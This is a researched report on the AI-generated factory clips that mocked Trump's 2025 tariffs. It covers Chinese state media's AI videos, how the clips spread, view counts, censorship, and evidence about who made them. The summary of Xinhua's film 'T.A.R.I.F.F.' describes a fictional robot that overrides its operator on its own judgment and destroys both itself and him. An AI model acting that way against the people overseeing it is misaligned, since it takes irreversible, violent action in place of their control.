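# The AI-generated videos of obese Americans in factories that mocked Trump's tariffs, April 2025

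## The tariff escalation and Chinese state media's first AI videos, 2 to 6 April 2025

In April 2025 the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other's goods to more than 100% in under two weeks. That month, short AI-generated videos that spread on Chinese and Western social media showed overweight, glum Americans sewing clothes and assembling phones on production lines. Some versions put President Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the businessman Elon Musk on the line instead. The videos mocked one of the stated aims of the tariffs, the return of manufacturing to the United States. Who made them, and on whose behalf, is still disputed.

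By then, Chinese state-owned media had published AI videos about the tariffs under their own names. The first appeared within hours of Trump's announcement.

### The tariffs, step by step

A tariff is a tax on imports, paid by the importing company. Chinese goods already faced several US tariffs when Trump announced a new round on 2 April 2025, a day he named "Liberation Day". Older US tariffs on Chinese goods averaged about 19%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). Trump had added another 20% in February and March 2025, saying China had not dealt with its part in the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China's tariffs on American goods averaged about 21%.

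The April round set tariffs of at least 10% on every country and 34% on China. *China Reacts*, an article from What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media, gives dates for most of the steps that came next. The table counts only the across-the-board tariffs that were new in 2025.

| Date announced | Step | US rate on Chinese goods | Chinese rate on US goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | The US adds 34% to its 20% of February and March | 54% | – |
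| 4 April | China replies with 34% | 54% | 34% |
| 8 April | The US raises its 34% to 84% | 104% | 34% |
| 9 April | China raises its 34% to 84% | 104% | 84% |
| 9 April | The US raises its 84% to 125% | 145% | 84% |
| 11 April | China raises its 84% to 125% | 145% | 125% |

Besides imposing duties in its first reply, China tightened export controls on rare earth minerals, filed a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization and suspended some American farm imports, according to a timeline in The Independent. Trump threatened a further 50 percentage points on 7 April and ordered them the next day. He then raised the rate to 125% in *Executive Order 14266* (Federal Register, 2025), giving China's 84% tariff on American goods as the reason. The same order suspended the higher rates for dozens of other trading partners for 90 days and left them at 10%, so from 9 April the escalation was between the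 United States and China.

Press reports put the peak American tariff at 125% or 145%, and both figures are right. The April levy alone reached 125%, and the White House clarified on 10 April that the 20% fentanyl duty was added to it. The Congressional Research Service gives higher peaks, 164% for the United States and 146% for China, because it includes duties from before 2025.

On 11 April China's finance ministry announced that it would not respond to any further American increase, because US goods no longer had a market in China at these rates. Beijing dismissed the American strategy as "a joke", according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. That same day Trump's administration exempted smartphones, computers and some other electronics from the new tariffs, so the 125% rate did not apply to phones like those Americans assemble in the factory clips.

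Tariff rates in late 2026 are far lower. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that rates in July averaged about 36.5% on Chinese goods and 31% on American goods. On 25 November the United States proposed a further 20% tariff on Chinese goods (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026), but it has yet to take effect.

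### Reindustrialization and the "peasants" remark

In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14257* (2025), issued on 2 April, Trump justified the tariffs by blaming large and persistent trade deficits for the "hollowing out" of American manufacturing. By the order's figures, the country lost around 5 million manufacturing jobs between 1997 and 2024, and its share of world manufacturing output fell from 28.4% in 2001 to 17.4% in 2023. Trump linked those losses to falling rates of family formation and to opioid abuse in the places where the factories had been. He also claimed that every manufacturing job creates 7 to 12 more in related industries. Tariffs are supposed to help by making foreign goods more expensive, which gives companies a reason to produce at home.

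The order describes domestic capacity as most urgent in advanced sectors such as cars, shipbuilding, pharmaceuticals, technology products, machine tools and metals, and it does not list sewing. To that extent the factory clips caricature the policy. They have some basis, though, because the tariff also applied to clothing and textiles, and making these in the United States would require people to sew. What's on Weibo ranks clothing and textiles third among China's exports to the United States, behind electronics and a group made up of furniture, household goods and toys.

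Vice President Vance gave the mockery a more personal target when he defended the tariffs on Fox News in the week of the announcement. He complained that the United States was running up debt to buy what other countries made, then said, as quoted by the Taipei Times, "we borrow money from Chinese peasants to buy the things those Chinese peasants manufacture."

Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 8 April, telling reporters that it was "surprising and sad to hear such ignorant and disrespectful remarks" from the vice president. The South China Morning Post's *Vance, Leavitt face Chinese social media backlash after sweeping Trump tariffs* used a much harsher translation, with "pathetic" instead of "sad". The Taipei Times considered the response a rare case of China directly rebuking a top American leader.

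Some Chinese internet users answered the word "peasants" by pointing to China's high-speed trains and 5G networks. Others said that Chinese people wore fine silk when Westerners still dressed in animal skins, and concluded that the Americans were the real country bumpkins. Users also joked about eyeliner, which Vance is persistently rumoured to wear, and one proposed halting eyeliner exports as "precision retaliation". By the time Lin spoke, or within a day or so, users were sharing memes of Vance, Trump and other officials in factory jobs. These memes turned the remark around by showing the officials as the ones who manufacture things for others.

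### Who can see what

The Chinese and Western publics mostly use different platforms, which affects how to read claims about where a video was popular. The relevant platforms in mainland China are Weibo, a site for short public posts much like X, and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app. TikTok is Douyin's counterpart for the rest of the world. Mainland users cannot ordinarily open TikTok, and the authorities block X and YouTube. To reach these sites, they need a VPN (virtual private network), software that sends traffic through a server in another country. People abroad can look at Weibo and Douyin, but language is the main barrier because nearly everything there is in Chinese.

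A video therefore rarely reaches the other audience unless somebody downloads it from Douyin and posts it on TikTok or X, or the reverse. That person may not be the one who made it.

What's on Weibo found that official channels had started and promoted the biggest tariff hashtags on Weibo, though deleted images and censored comment sections showed how sensitive the subject could be. On 9 April, nearly all of the ten most-viewed hashtags concerned the tariffs. A hashtag about China raising its tariffs to 125% had passed 500 million views by the evening of 11 April.

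The Chinese government uses X to address foreigners, though it blocks the service for most of its own citizens. Mao Ning, another spokesperson for the foreign ministry, used X to post footage of a 1953 speech in which Mao Zedong vowed to fight the Korean War for as long as it took. A state-run think tank and the news outlet Guancha had posted part of the speech on Weibo on 9 April, so official accounts sent the same footage and message to both foreign and Chinese audiences.

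### Three official AI videos

Chinese state media aimed its first AI videos about the April tariffs mainly at foreign audiences. The English-language state broadcaster CGTN published the earliest, a music video called "Look What You Taxed Us Through", on 3 April. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, said it came out only hours after Trump's announcement. Generative tools would explain how CGTN made a video with lyrics, vocals and subtitles in two languages so quickly, but Trump had named the date well in advance, so CGTN could also have prepared.

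The song lasts 2 minutes and 42 seconds and borrows its title from Taylor Swift's hit "Look What You Made Me Do". A synthetic female voice sings as an American consumer addressing Trump directly. Time magazine quoted the line "Groceries cost a kidney, gas a lung." In the Reuters report *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs*, Slodkowski and Li described images of car factories, humanoid robots dancing in burned-out streets, and a woman at a kitchen table staring at an empty fork. The video ends with criticism of the tariffs quoted from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, and The Economist.

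The intended audience is clearly American, or at least people who follow American politics in English. The use of American and British authorities at the end also suggests this, since a viewer who distrusts CGTN may still trust Yale. The Chinese subtitles suggest that the video may also have been meant for viewers in China. One line is poorly suited to Americans. The voice laments that tariffs "killed our cheap Chinese cars", but Chinese brands had sold almost no cars in the United States before April 2025.

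CGTN put the words "An AI-Generated Song" in the song's full title and joked in the caption, "Track is AI-generated. The debt crisis? 100 percent human-made." Taken literally, these labels cover only the music. BGR, a technology news site, thought the pictures were a mixture of real footage and AI material.

Xinhua, the state news agency, released a science fiction film called "T.A.R.I.F.F." on 3 April through its English-language social media brand, New China TV, and promoted it on Xinhua's X account the following day. In the film, which runs for 3 minutes and 18 seconds, a sinister American official called Dr. Mallory switches on a robot, the Technical Artificial Robot for International Fiscal Functions, and instructs it to protect the American people by taxing imports. The robot begins with moderate tariffs and reports that industrial production is up, but Mallory demands more. Under "aggressive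 tariffs", unemployment and living costs rise and trade suffers, and the robot realises that it is harming the people it was built to protect. The two argue about the greater good, and the robot then destroys itself and Mallory.

For propaganda, this is a fairly careful economic argument. Xinhua concedes in the script that some tariffs can do what Trump wanted, and blames the damage on excessive ones. It has an American machine deliver the verdict in English, on YouTube and X, where few mainland viewers would see it. Xinhua disclosed the use of AI in the video's description with the tag "#AIGC", short for "artificial-intelligence-generated content". The abbreviation is common in China, but Time spelled it out for its readers, and a casual American viewer could easily have missed its meaning.

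The Chinese foreign ministry posted the third video on 3 April, through its spokesperson account on X, with the question "What kind of world do you want to live in?" The video has no characters and hardly a plot. Set to John Lennon's "Imagine" and the charity single "We Are the World", it presents a choice between an "imperfect world", which contains greed and tariffs, and one of "shared prosperity" and "global solidarity". CGTN had addressed American shoppers, but the ministry seems to have had in mind people in the other countries on which Trump had just imposed tariffs. The songs are known in most countries, and the video appeals to fellowship among nations rather than to concern about grocery prices.

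Disclosure is weakest for the ministry's film. Time called the images a mix of real and "seemingly" AI-generated ones, which suggests that its reporter had to judge by eye. The text of the post contained only the question and a globe emoji. BGR wrote that the Chinese clips all carried clear disclaimers. That is true of CGTN's and Xinhua's, but BGR may not have had the ministry's film in mind, so its statement is weak evidence that the film carried one.

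The number of people who watched the videos is unknown. Neither Time nor Slodkowski and Li reported a view count, and the 500 million views on Weibo were for a hashtag about a tariff rate, not a video. Some of the audience must have come through the Western press, which described the videos at length as a curiosity and quoted the lyrics. That publicity is useful to a state broadcaster with a message for Americans, but a reader who finds the song through an article headed "China AI videos mocking tariffs" also learns immediately where it came from.

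## The factory clips and how they spread, 7 to 18 April 2025

The best-known factory clip came from a small TikTok account, axiang67, which uses the display name Ben Lau. The 32-second video shows obese Americans sitting in rows in dingy factories, sewing clothes and soldering smartphones. They all look tired and miserable. Traditional Chinese music plays throughout, and at the end the picture fades to Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again", in bold letters on a black background. Viewers need hardly any language to follow the clip, whereas CGTN and Xinhua had argued against the tariffs in English lyrics and dialogue a few days earlier.

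Before posting the video, the account had about 1,000 followers and three other videos, according to *China mock America with humiliating AI video following Trump’s tariffs* (2025), an article on the British entertainment and news site JOE. The article dates the post to Monday 7 April. Bored Panda's *Making Fun Of People At Work?* gives 8 April, but 7 April fits better because a copy was already on X that day.

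### Brands and politicians

A sequel followed within days. The Daily Dot's *The Chinese trolled America with a viral AI sweatshop video* finds it more brutal than the first video. The workers, who made generic products in the first, now work for Nike, Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, surrounded by banners and hats that read "Made in America". In the last shot, the four companies' signs topple over under a rusty sky. The music is now an American song, "Proud Mary", and the closing words are "Make America Rich Again", according to The New York Sun's *China Mocks Trump’s Tariffs With Snarky A.I.-Generated Videos*. TIME described what is probably the same clip, in which one man lifts a burger to his mouth as he works and another rests his head on his sewing machine. The Daily Dot noticed that the burger appears from nowhere, a common kind of error in AI video at the time.

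The brands make the sequel more pointed than the original. Yuan Mei, an economist at Singapore Management University, told TIME that Chinese social media users first asked which American products would become more expensive under China's tariffs, then realised that many brands are American but few everyday products come from American factories. Nike and Apple are good examples, but Tesla is not, since it already builds cars in California and Texas.

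Other clips showed politicians as factory workers. *AI-generated meme mocking Donald Trump and Elon Musk working in factory* (Vij, 2025) describes Trump, Musk, Vance and others in blue jumpsuits, concentrating hard as they thread black laces into black trainers. Another version shows Trump, Vance and Musk assembling iPhones. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, also found clips of Trump and his allies cleaning toilets under a portrait of Xi Jinping, and of ordinary Americans struggling to build cars and pick crops.

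Gwen Bouvier, who researches social media at Shanghai International Studies University, saw the videos as a joke about Vance's rudeness, and so as a response to his "peasants" remark (quoted in Agence France-Presse, *Chinese netizens are trolling Trump's trade war with viral memes*, 2025). That explanation fits the clips with politicians, which are funny because they show powerful men doing the work Vance had looked down on. It fits the original clip less well, because that clip ridicules workers and Vance does not appear in it.

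### Who made which

On 18 April, AFP published stills of the workers and the politicians under a single credit, "JamboAI/Xiang67", without saying which account had made which. The sewing and phone-assembly clip is the easier one to attribute. TIME embedded the axiang67 post, and Indicator, Bored Panda and Know Your Meme's *What's Up With The 'United States And China Trade War'?* (2025) all link the clip to that account. AFP's "Xiang67" is almost certainly the same user.

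By elimination, JamboAI probably made the version with Trump, Vance and Musk, but MEAWW's *Viral Chinese AI video showing Trump and Elon Musk working in factory* credits the shoe-factory clip to axiang67. That credit is not strong evidence, because MEAWW, an entertainment news site, relied partly on Vij's article, which does not name a maker. The sequel's maker is unknown, as neither The Daily Dot nor The New York Sun names one.

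Even for the first clip, the evidence shows who posted it but not necessarily who made it. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who produce AI videos for a living. One described taking popular videos from Douyin and posting them on platforms abroad. No one has produced an earlier Douyin copy of the axiang67 clip, but TIME was right to write that the source of the original videos was unclear.

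### How to make a factory clip in spring 2025

AI video tools in April 2025 mostly produced single shots of a few seconds, so the maker of a 32-second clip with several scenes would generate the shots separately. They could type a description of each shot, or generate a still image and have the tool animate it. They then joined the usable shots in an ordinary editing app and added music and a closing title. Most generators at the time produced silent video, which helps explain why these clips depend so much on their soundtracks.

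Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, was a typical tool. It generated 5 or 10 seconds of video at a time, and its basic subscription cost about $10 a month, enough for roughly 33 five-second shots in the standard mode. A 32-second video needs seven shots of that length, so one month's subscription would have covered four or five attempts at each. TIME, AFP and Indicator do not name the tool that any of the makers used, so this only illustrates the likely cost. It is consistent with what producers told Tang and Wikström, that the work was nearly free, easy to learn and possible at home with just a phone.

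The caption on the axiang67 post contained Trump's slogan and hashtags for "tariff" and "America", but did not mention AI. Press descriptions of the clip do not mention a label on the video either, though TikTok may have added one. CGTN and Xinhua had disclosed more. The post's lack of disclosure probably deceived few people. In the replies that journalists quoted, Americans argue about the joke, and nobody mistakes the factory for a real one.

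### From TikTok to X and the press

Gabor Gurbacs, a cryptocurrency strategist, posted the clip on X on 7 April, calling it one of the "Chinese memes on American re-industrialization". Another X user, Damon Chen, reposted it with a laughing-crying emoji, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By 9 April, JOE and Know Your Meme had written about it. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted an "AI-made video" on the same theme on X on 10 April. The British press had covered the version with the politicians by 11 April, and AFP distributed a report on the memes internationally a week later.

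Wilkins wrote in *China Creates Mocking AI Video of Average Americans Working in Garment Factory* that the clip went viral on Chinese social media before it reached Americans. Know Your Meme also begins its history with videos on Douyin. Neither cites a dated post on a mainland platform, and the earliest dated copies are on TikTok and X. The clip may therefore have become popular abroad first, or in both places at once. It was popular in China soon afterwards. Ashley Dudarenok, who runs a consumer research consultancy covering China and Hong Kong, told TIME that the caricature was "absolutely everywhere".

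Other users copied the format on TikTok. Indicator found that hundreds of videos mocking Trump's plans for American industry had reused the music from the axiang67 post. TikTok's credit for the track translates as "original music – Ben Lau", but the app gives a similar credit to almost any audio that a user uploads with a video, so Lau may not have written it.

### The view counts

| Views | What the figure covers | Date of the figure | Reported by |
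|---|---|---|---|
| over 600,000 | The axiang67 post on TikTok | about 9 April | Bored Panda |
| over 6 million | The same clip on "social media" | about 9 April | Bored Panda |
| over 5 million | The same clip after its repost on X | 9 or 10 April | JOE |
| over 1 million | The same clip, platform not given | about 10 April | Dawn |
| 19 million, "allegedly" | The same clip on X | mid-April | Indicator |
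| almost 31 million | 21 clips together | mid-April | Indicator |

Some accounts also give 7 million for X, without a post or date that would allow a check.

Much of the variation in the reported view counts comes from counting different posts. Several people uploaded the clip to X, so a journalist who looked at one upload would get a lower number than one who added up a few. The date of the count also matters, since a post with 5 million views on 9 April could have had far more a week later. None of the figures is a count of people, and the platforms define a view differently. X adds a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past it, while TikTok adds one when the video starts to play.

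Despite these problems, the difference between the platforms is too large for timing to explain. JOE's figure for the clip's views on X is about eight times Bored Panda's figure for the original on TikTok. Most of the video's reach came from people on X with larger audiences than the original TikTok account, which had 1,000 followers.

Indicator's total of 31 million views is less certain than its precision suggests. The writer added up the views of 21 "widely-shared" videos but did not list them or explain how the search worked. It is also unclear whether the total covers Douyin and Weibo, or whether it includes the clip that allegedly had 19 million views. If it does include that clip, the clip accounts for about three fifths of the total, and the other 20 videos average around 600,000 views each. The search also left out less successful videos, presumably including most of the hundreds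 that reused the music, so 31 million is better read as a minimum for the genre as a whole.

### Do Americans want factory jobs?

Mark Cogan, an American who teaches peace and conflict studies in Japan, told TIME of the clips, "The joke is Americans don't want to do those jobs." TIME supported this with two figures from a poll by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade. In the poll, 80% of Americans agreed that the country would be better off if more people worked in manufacturing, but only 25% thought they would be better off working in a factory. Another 73% disagreed with the second statement, and 2% already had a factory job.

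The Cato Institute surveyed 2,000 Americans with the polling company YouGov in 2024, before the clips appeared. The results became widely known only in April 2025, when the Financial Times charted them and the pollster Frank Luntz shared the chart on X on 13 April, as Fortune (2025) reported. Younger adults were the most interested in factory work, but even among those aged 18 to 29, only 36% were interested.

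These numbers support the joke less than they seem to. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, around five times the number who now work in manufacturing. The second question also asked people to compare a factory job with their present situation. A nurse or an accountant can sensibly prefer their present job and still want factory jobs for people who earn less. The two answers are somewhat inconsistent, but someone can also reasonably want more people to go into nursing or farming without wanting to do it themselves.

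The supply of workers is a harder problem for Trump's plan. TIME reported that just under 13 million Americans worked in manufacturing in March 2025 and just over 7 million were unemployed. China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers. If every unemployed American had taken a factory job, the US manufacturing workforce would still have been only about a fifth the size of China's.

Manufacturing employment has since fallen and recovered. It stood at 12,673,000 in January 2025, when Trump took office, according to official data in fromeach's *MINUS 35,000 / ROARING BACK* (2026). By December 2025 it had dropped by more than 90,000. Curl's *Trump’s ‘Liberation Day’ Tariffs Failed to Revive Manufacturing, New Report Finds* (2026) cites a report from former vice president Mike Pence's think tank that put the loss at 89,000 in the ten months after the tariff announcement. Employment then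 rose through most of 2026. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) gives 12.7 million for November, up 104,000 in a year and very slightly above the January 2025 level.

Tariffs may not have caused the rise. Wolf Street links it to strong orders from the boom in AI infrastructure. Spending on factory construction fell by 28.5% between January 2025 and July 2026. The economist Menzie Chinn (2026) doubts how far the recovery goes in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, pointing out that the payroll company ADP's count of jobs has been essentially flat and that the official data show very little recovery among production workers, the people the clips depict. Twenty months after the tariffs, Americans have not returned to production lines in large numbers. It is still hard to tell whether they would refuse such jobs, because so few new ones have appeared.

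### American replies

JOE thought the clip's commenters were either Chinese or American opponents of Trump. Other journalists collected more mixed replies. Some Americans simply enjoyed the joke, like the Reddit user quoted by Wilkins who called the video fake because it had "no mobility scooters". Left-wing users called the tariff plan "The Great Leap Backward", after Mao Zedong's disastrous industrial campaign. Trump's supporters disagreed among themselves about whether this kind of work was desirable. Reporters chose these posts, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

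Many of the objections came from people who thought factory work had dignity. One commenter's mother had worked in a sewing factory for 15 years and raised her children without welfare after their father left. Another's father had assembled circuit boards on Long Island until the work went away in the 1990s, and the people at the plant had seemed happy. These commenters thought the clip misrepresented the mood on the factory floor and insulted people who had done the work. Some viewers called it racist. A Bored Panda reader argued that the people disrespecting the working class were those offended by the sight of Americans in these jobs.

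Others replied that no American would sit in those rows, because new factories in the United States would use robots. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said much the same. When a CBS interviewer suggested that robots would fill the jobs, he answered, "It's automated factories", though he promised that Americans would build and operate them. Automated factories would not resemble the sweatshop in the clip, but they would weaken Trump's promise, because factories that need few workers cannot restore many of the jobs that the first group of commenters remembered with pride.

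One X user turned the joke on China, arguing that Chinese factories still employ people for such tasks only because they "work for peanuts". The clips do borrow from Chinese industry, and MEAWW noted that the workers in one iPhone version wear grey uniforms like those at Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones in China. A viewer who finds the scene humiliating for Americans must also think it a poor way to earn a living for the millions of Chinese people who do such work. Dudarenok had seen comments from people in China asking why Americans would want jobs that Chinese people no longer want, and others joking that manufacturers already moving to Vietnam and Africa could now consider America.

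## Whether the clips were independent satire or state-aided propaganda

Anyone who read only the headlines in the second week of April could have concluded that the Chinese government had made the factory clips. JOE and The New York Sun both described "China" as mocking America or its tariffs, and Wilkins went further with "China Creates". The articles themselves were worded more carefully. JOE thought the maker was a Chinese TikTok user, and Wilkins wrote about Chinese netizens. Journalists often use a country's name for its people. This rarely matters much, but it did here because the Chinese state had published its own AI videos about the tariffs a few days earlier.

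The government could have made the clips, paid for them, or spread them through its own accounts or disguised ones. It could also have simply let them circulate on platforms where its censors were deleting other posts about the tariffs. There is good evidence that the state tolerated this kind of mockery, but very little that it made the clips.

### Tracing the claims of official involvement

The most explicit claim is in Switzer (2025), *AI-Generated Posts Mock U.S. Trade War and Tariffs*, published on 13 April by the celebrity news site Wonderwall. Switzer wrote that Chinese government officials and media outlets had posted the footage of Trump, Musk and Vance on the production line, but named none of them and cited no post. The passage closely resembles one in Metro World News' *China escalates the trade war with AI*, which came out about two days earlier and also mentions the missing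 MAGA lettering on Vance's red hat. Either one article borrowed from the other or both used the same source, so they probably aren't independent reports.

Under a headline about Trump and Musk in a Nike factory, Metro World News attributes AI content mocking American trade policy to accounts linked to state media and officials. It gives two official posts as examples, but neither has anything to do with factories.

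One is by Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, who shared a picture of a red MAGA hat on X. *中国网民嘲讽美国离不开「中国制造」* (德才, 2025), an article from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, describes the picture in the most detail. The hat has a "Made in China" label, and its price tag shows $50 crossed out and replaced with $77. That increase is exactly 54%, the US tariff rate on Chinese goods after the 2 April announcement, so whoever made the picture may have used that rate. Trump's official online shop still charged $50 and listed the hat as American-made.

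The other post came from Beijing Business Daily, a state-run newspaper. Trump's tariffs covered the Heard and McDonald Islands, which have no human inhabitants, and the paper responded with AI images of penguins in caps reading "Make America Go Away". Wakerell-Cruz's *Chinese AI memes mock American workers, Trump, tariffs* cites the penguins and CGTN's song as examples of state media picking up on the trend for such memes. But the song came out four days before the first factory clip, so that clip cannot have prompted it.

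Chinese diplomats also attacked the tariffs on X. The Daily Dot's *China's official X accounts go scorched earth on Trump tariffs* describes posts from the San Francisco consulate ("Liberation of Depression?") and the embassy in Washington, which reposted Mao Ning's warning that tariffs had fuelled the Great Depression. An infographic about China's retaliation had 12 million views. None of the posts described is a factory clip. Officials who taunted Trump this openly had little obvious reason to use an anonymous TikTok account, though a joke about fat, miserable workers is cruder than anything they published under their own names.

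Nobody has linked the claim that officials posted the factory clips to a specific post, but it could still be true. Metro World News mentions a compilation of the videos by "a Chinese channel" that it does not name, and Chinese state bodies run many accounts on Weibo and Douyin. To rule out a repost there, someone would have to search those accounts systematically, including any deleted posts.

### The makers and their motives

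The first clip came from a small, nearly empty account. It could have been an amateur's account or a disposable one set up by a propaganda office, so this alone proves little. The account also did not pretend to be American, which matters more. The video has traditional Chinese music, and the music credit in the post that TIME embedded is in simplified Chinese characters. TikTok normally writes that credit in the language of the uploader's app, which suggests the uploader came from mainland China, Singapore or Malaysia. The surname Lau, however, is a Cantonese spelling common in Hong Kong and among Chinese families overseas. The poster's nationality and location are unconfirmed.

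The hundreds of imitations that reused the music also look like ordinary TikTok behaviour, since the app makes it easy to add an existing track to a new video. Fake accounts could do the same, but there is no published evidence that the imitators' accounts were run by the same operator or posted in coordinated bursts.

AFP interviewed one poster of anti-American videos, a 37-year-old man in Liaoning, in northeastern China, who uses the name "Buddhawangwang". His dozens of TikTok videos had drawn tens of millions of views. In one, he opens his empty hands to show that he buys nothing from the United States. He told AFP that he moved to California in 2019 and gave up his green card four years later, angry at prejudice against China, according to a longer version of the agency's report in The Star, *Chinese vent anger at Trump's trade war with memes, mockery* (2025). He called the posts a way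 of "venting my anger". There is no sign that he made any of the factory clips. If his account is true, it shows that a private person can be motivated enough to make many videos of this kind.

Money is another motive. Index on Censorship's *Tariffs and tight control* (2025) describes cyber nationalism (patriotic online activity by influencers, bloggers and ordinary users) as a trade in which the most successful earn millions from advertising and merchandise. The first factory clip probably earned nothing directly, because it lasted 32 seconds and TikTok's main scheme for paying creators required 10,000 followers and videos of more than a minute. It could still have attracted followers from whom the account's owner could profit later. The commercial producers whom Tang and Wikström interviewed worked with popular videos for much the same reason, without necessarily caring about tariffs.

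The software is weaker evidence of who was behind the clips. In *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers*, Barmack, a film and television producer, thought they bore the hallmarks of Kling but acknowledged that the tool was unknown. Even if it was Kling, that would not show state involvement, because Kling sold subscriptions to the public in China and abroad. Barmack also calls the clips both satire and Chinese propaganda, which is defensible as a description of their effect but doesn't establish who commissioned them, if anyone did.

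### What the censors removed and what they left

The Chinese state influenced which tariff posts people in China could read. On 9 April, the day the 104% rate took effect, Weibo began to block most searches and hashtags containing "tariff" or "104" and showed users an error message instead, according to the Reuters report in Interaksyon's *China censors some tariff-related content on social media* (2025). WeChat, China's main messaging app, also took down a wide range of posts in which Chinese companies described how the tariffs were hurting them, according to Reuters findings in Deccan Herald's *China censors some tariff-related content on social media* (2025). All comments under the hashtag "The United States will impose a 104% tariff on Chinese ..." disappeared.

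Mockery of the United States was very popular on Weibo during the same days. The state broadcaster CCTV started a hashtag about America fighting a trade war while begging for eggs, which were then scarce and expensive in the US. Dao Insights (2025), a site on Chinese marketing and consumer trends, reported that the hashtag topped Weibo's Hot Search list on 9 April with 170 million views. Nine days later, AFP reported that it had 230 million.

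Some tariff hashtags still trended despite the blocking. One about the foreign ministry's response to the 104% tariff was trending on 9 April, and two days later one about China's own 125% rate topped the trending list. The censors appear to have been filtering by message as well as by keyword. According to Index on Censorship, they usually block anything that goes viral and makes the government look bad, suppress what might cause public anger or unrest, and promote what reflects well on the country. Under those rules, they would block a company's complaint about lost American orders but readily allow a video of Americans failing at factory work.

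The factory clips were therefore the kind of content that the censors leave alone, and What's on Weibo lists memes about America as a future manufacturing hub among that week's most popular. The censors also left alone a viral AI song on Douyin. Arise News' *China Uses Korean War References, AI Memes To Counter Trump's Criticism* quotes the lyric "Peasants, peasants, listen up!", a reference to Vance's remark.

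The clips' survival on Weibo and Douyin is evidence that Chinese censors permitted them, but it is almost no help in identifying who made them, because a censor who approves of a joke will leave it up whether a ministry or a student made it. The earliest dated copies are also on TikTok and X, where Chinese censors cannot delete posts as they can on Weibo. Journalists could name the state broadcaster that started the eggs hashtag, but no one has named a state source for any of the factory clips.

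Permitting patriotic jokes should produce more of them over time, without anyone having to order them. Their makers can expect the work to stay up and perhaps earn money, while people who worry publicly about their jobs can expect censors to delete their posts. This censorship also distorts what outsiders see. Yuan Mei, the economist TIME interviewed, judged from social media that most Chinese people supported their government's response and that only a small share wanted to yield. Mei may be right, but censors had removed many of the worried comments from those platforms.

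### Who spread the clips abroad

The only state outlet known to have posted a factory clip is Russia's RT, which on 10 April presented the video as one circulating on Chinese social media. The clip had already been spreading on X since Gabor Gurbacs posted it three days earlier, so RT may have brought it a new audience but was not necessary for its popularity. RT's post is not evidence of an arrangement with Beijing either, since RT had its own reasons to mock America.

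Americans did much to spread the clips. Trump's opponents shared them because they agreed with the joke, and some of his supporters spread them further by arguing over them. Mark Cogan, a peace and conflict scholar, told TIME that this made the clips a "huge win for China", whoever was behind them. He argued that Americans had become so polarised that they no longer cared whose propaganda they were spreading, as long as it furthered their own message.

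Cogan's account of why people shared the clips is convincing, and it explains how a video from a tiny account could reach millions without an organised campaign. How much the clips helped Beijing is harder to judge. They may have made the tariffs look foolish to some viewers, but nobody measured whether they changed any minds, and many American replies were offended or defensive. Any gain for Beijing also doesn't help identify the maker, because Beijing gained from the rise in American egg prices too, which bird flu had helped to cause.

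### Comparison with known covert campaigns

Researchers who suspect a hidden campaign look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means fake or disguised accounts working together to mislead people about who is speaking. *Tariff Tirade*, a study by Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, describes an example from the same month as the clips, in which at least 1,070 fake accounts on X criticised Trump's tariffs.

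The accounts were crude. Nearly all had Western names run together, such as "BriannaShaw", and most had the default handles that X gives new users. Some listed their location as "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia". The operators copied biographies from LinkedIn and posts from real users, which led one account to reply to a post about a Japanese tulip fair with a comment on the US Constitution. On 15 April, a group of them posted links to the same Le Monde article 87 times in 19 minutes.

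| Mark of coordination | Graphika's network | The factory clips |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Posed as users in the US and elsewhere | The first account used Chinese music and made no claim to be American |
| Synchronised posting | 96.7% of accounts used one or more of eight hashtags on 15–18 April | No published timing data; the known copies appeared over several days |
| Copied material | Text and biographies taken from strangers | Many reposts and imitations, as with any popular meme |
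| Named people among the early sharers | None reported | Gurbacs and Chen on X |

Graphika could not attribute the network to a known operation or specific actor, but it judged the operators "very likely" (80–95% on its scale) to be aligned with China's interests. Its report does not mention the factory clips. The network is also unlikely to explain the clips' success, because its burst of hashtags began on 15 April, more than a week after the first clip appeared.

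Other fake accounts also posted about the tariffs. Margot Hardy, an analyst at Graphika, told the Japanese broadcaster NHK about cartoons that showed the tariffs as a bomb about to hurt ordinary people. The accounts that posted them probably belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked network that mixes political posts with generic spam. Cyabra's *"Made in China" or by Bots?* (2025) estimates that 37% of the profiles in X discussions of the tariffs between 10 and 16 April were fake. This figure warrants caution because Cyabra sells bot detection to companies and does not explain how it classified the profiles. Its examples concern Amazon sellers and luxury brands, and fake activity peaked on 14–16 April, again too late to have launched the factory clips.

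OpenAI can see what the operators of such campaigns ask its models to write. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes China-origin accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts both for and against the tariffs, apparently to deepen American divisions. The operators also generated profile pictures for invented personas, including US military veterans critical of Trump, and asked what time of day to post. Most of their posts on X received few or no likes. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports on another operation, "Sneer Review", which posted short comments on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook about subjects such as American foreign aid and a Taiwanese game.

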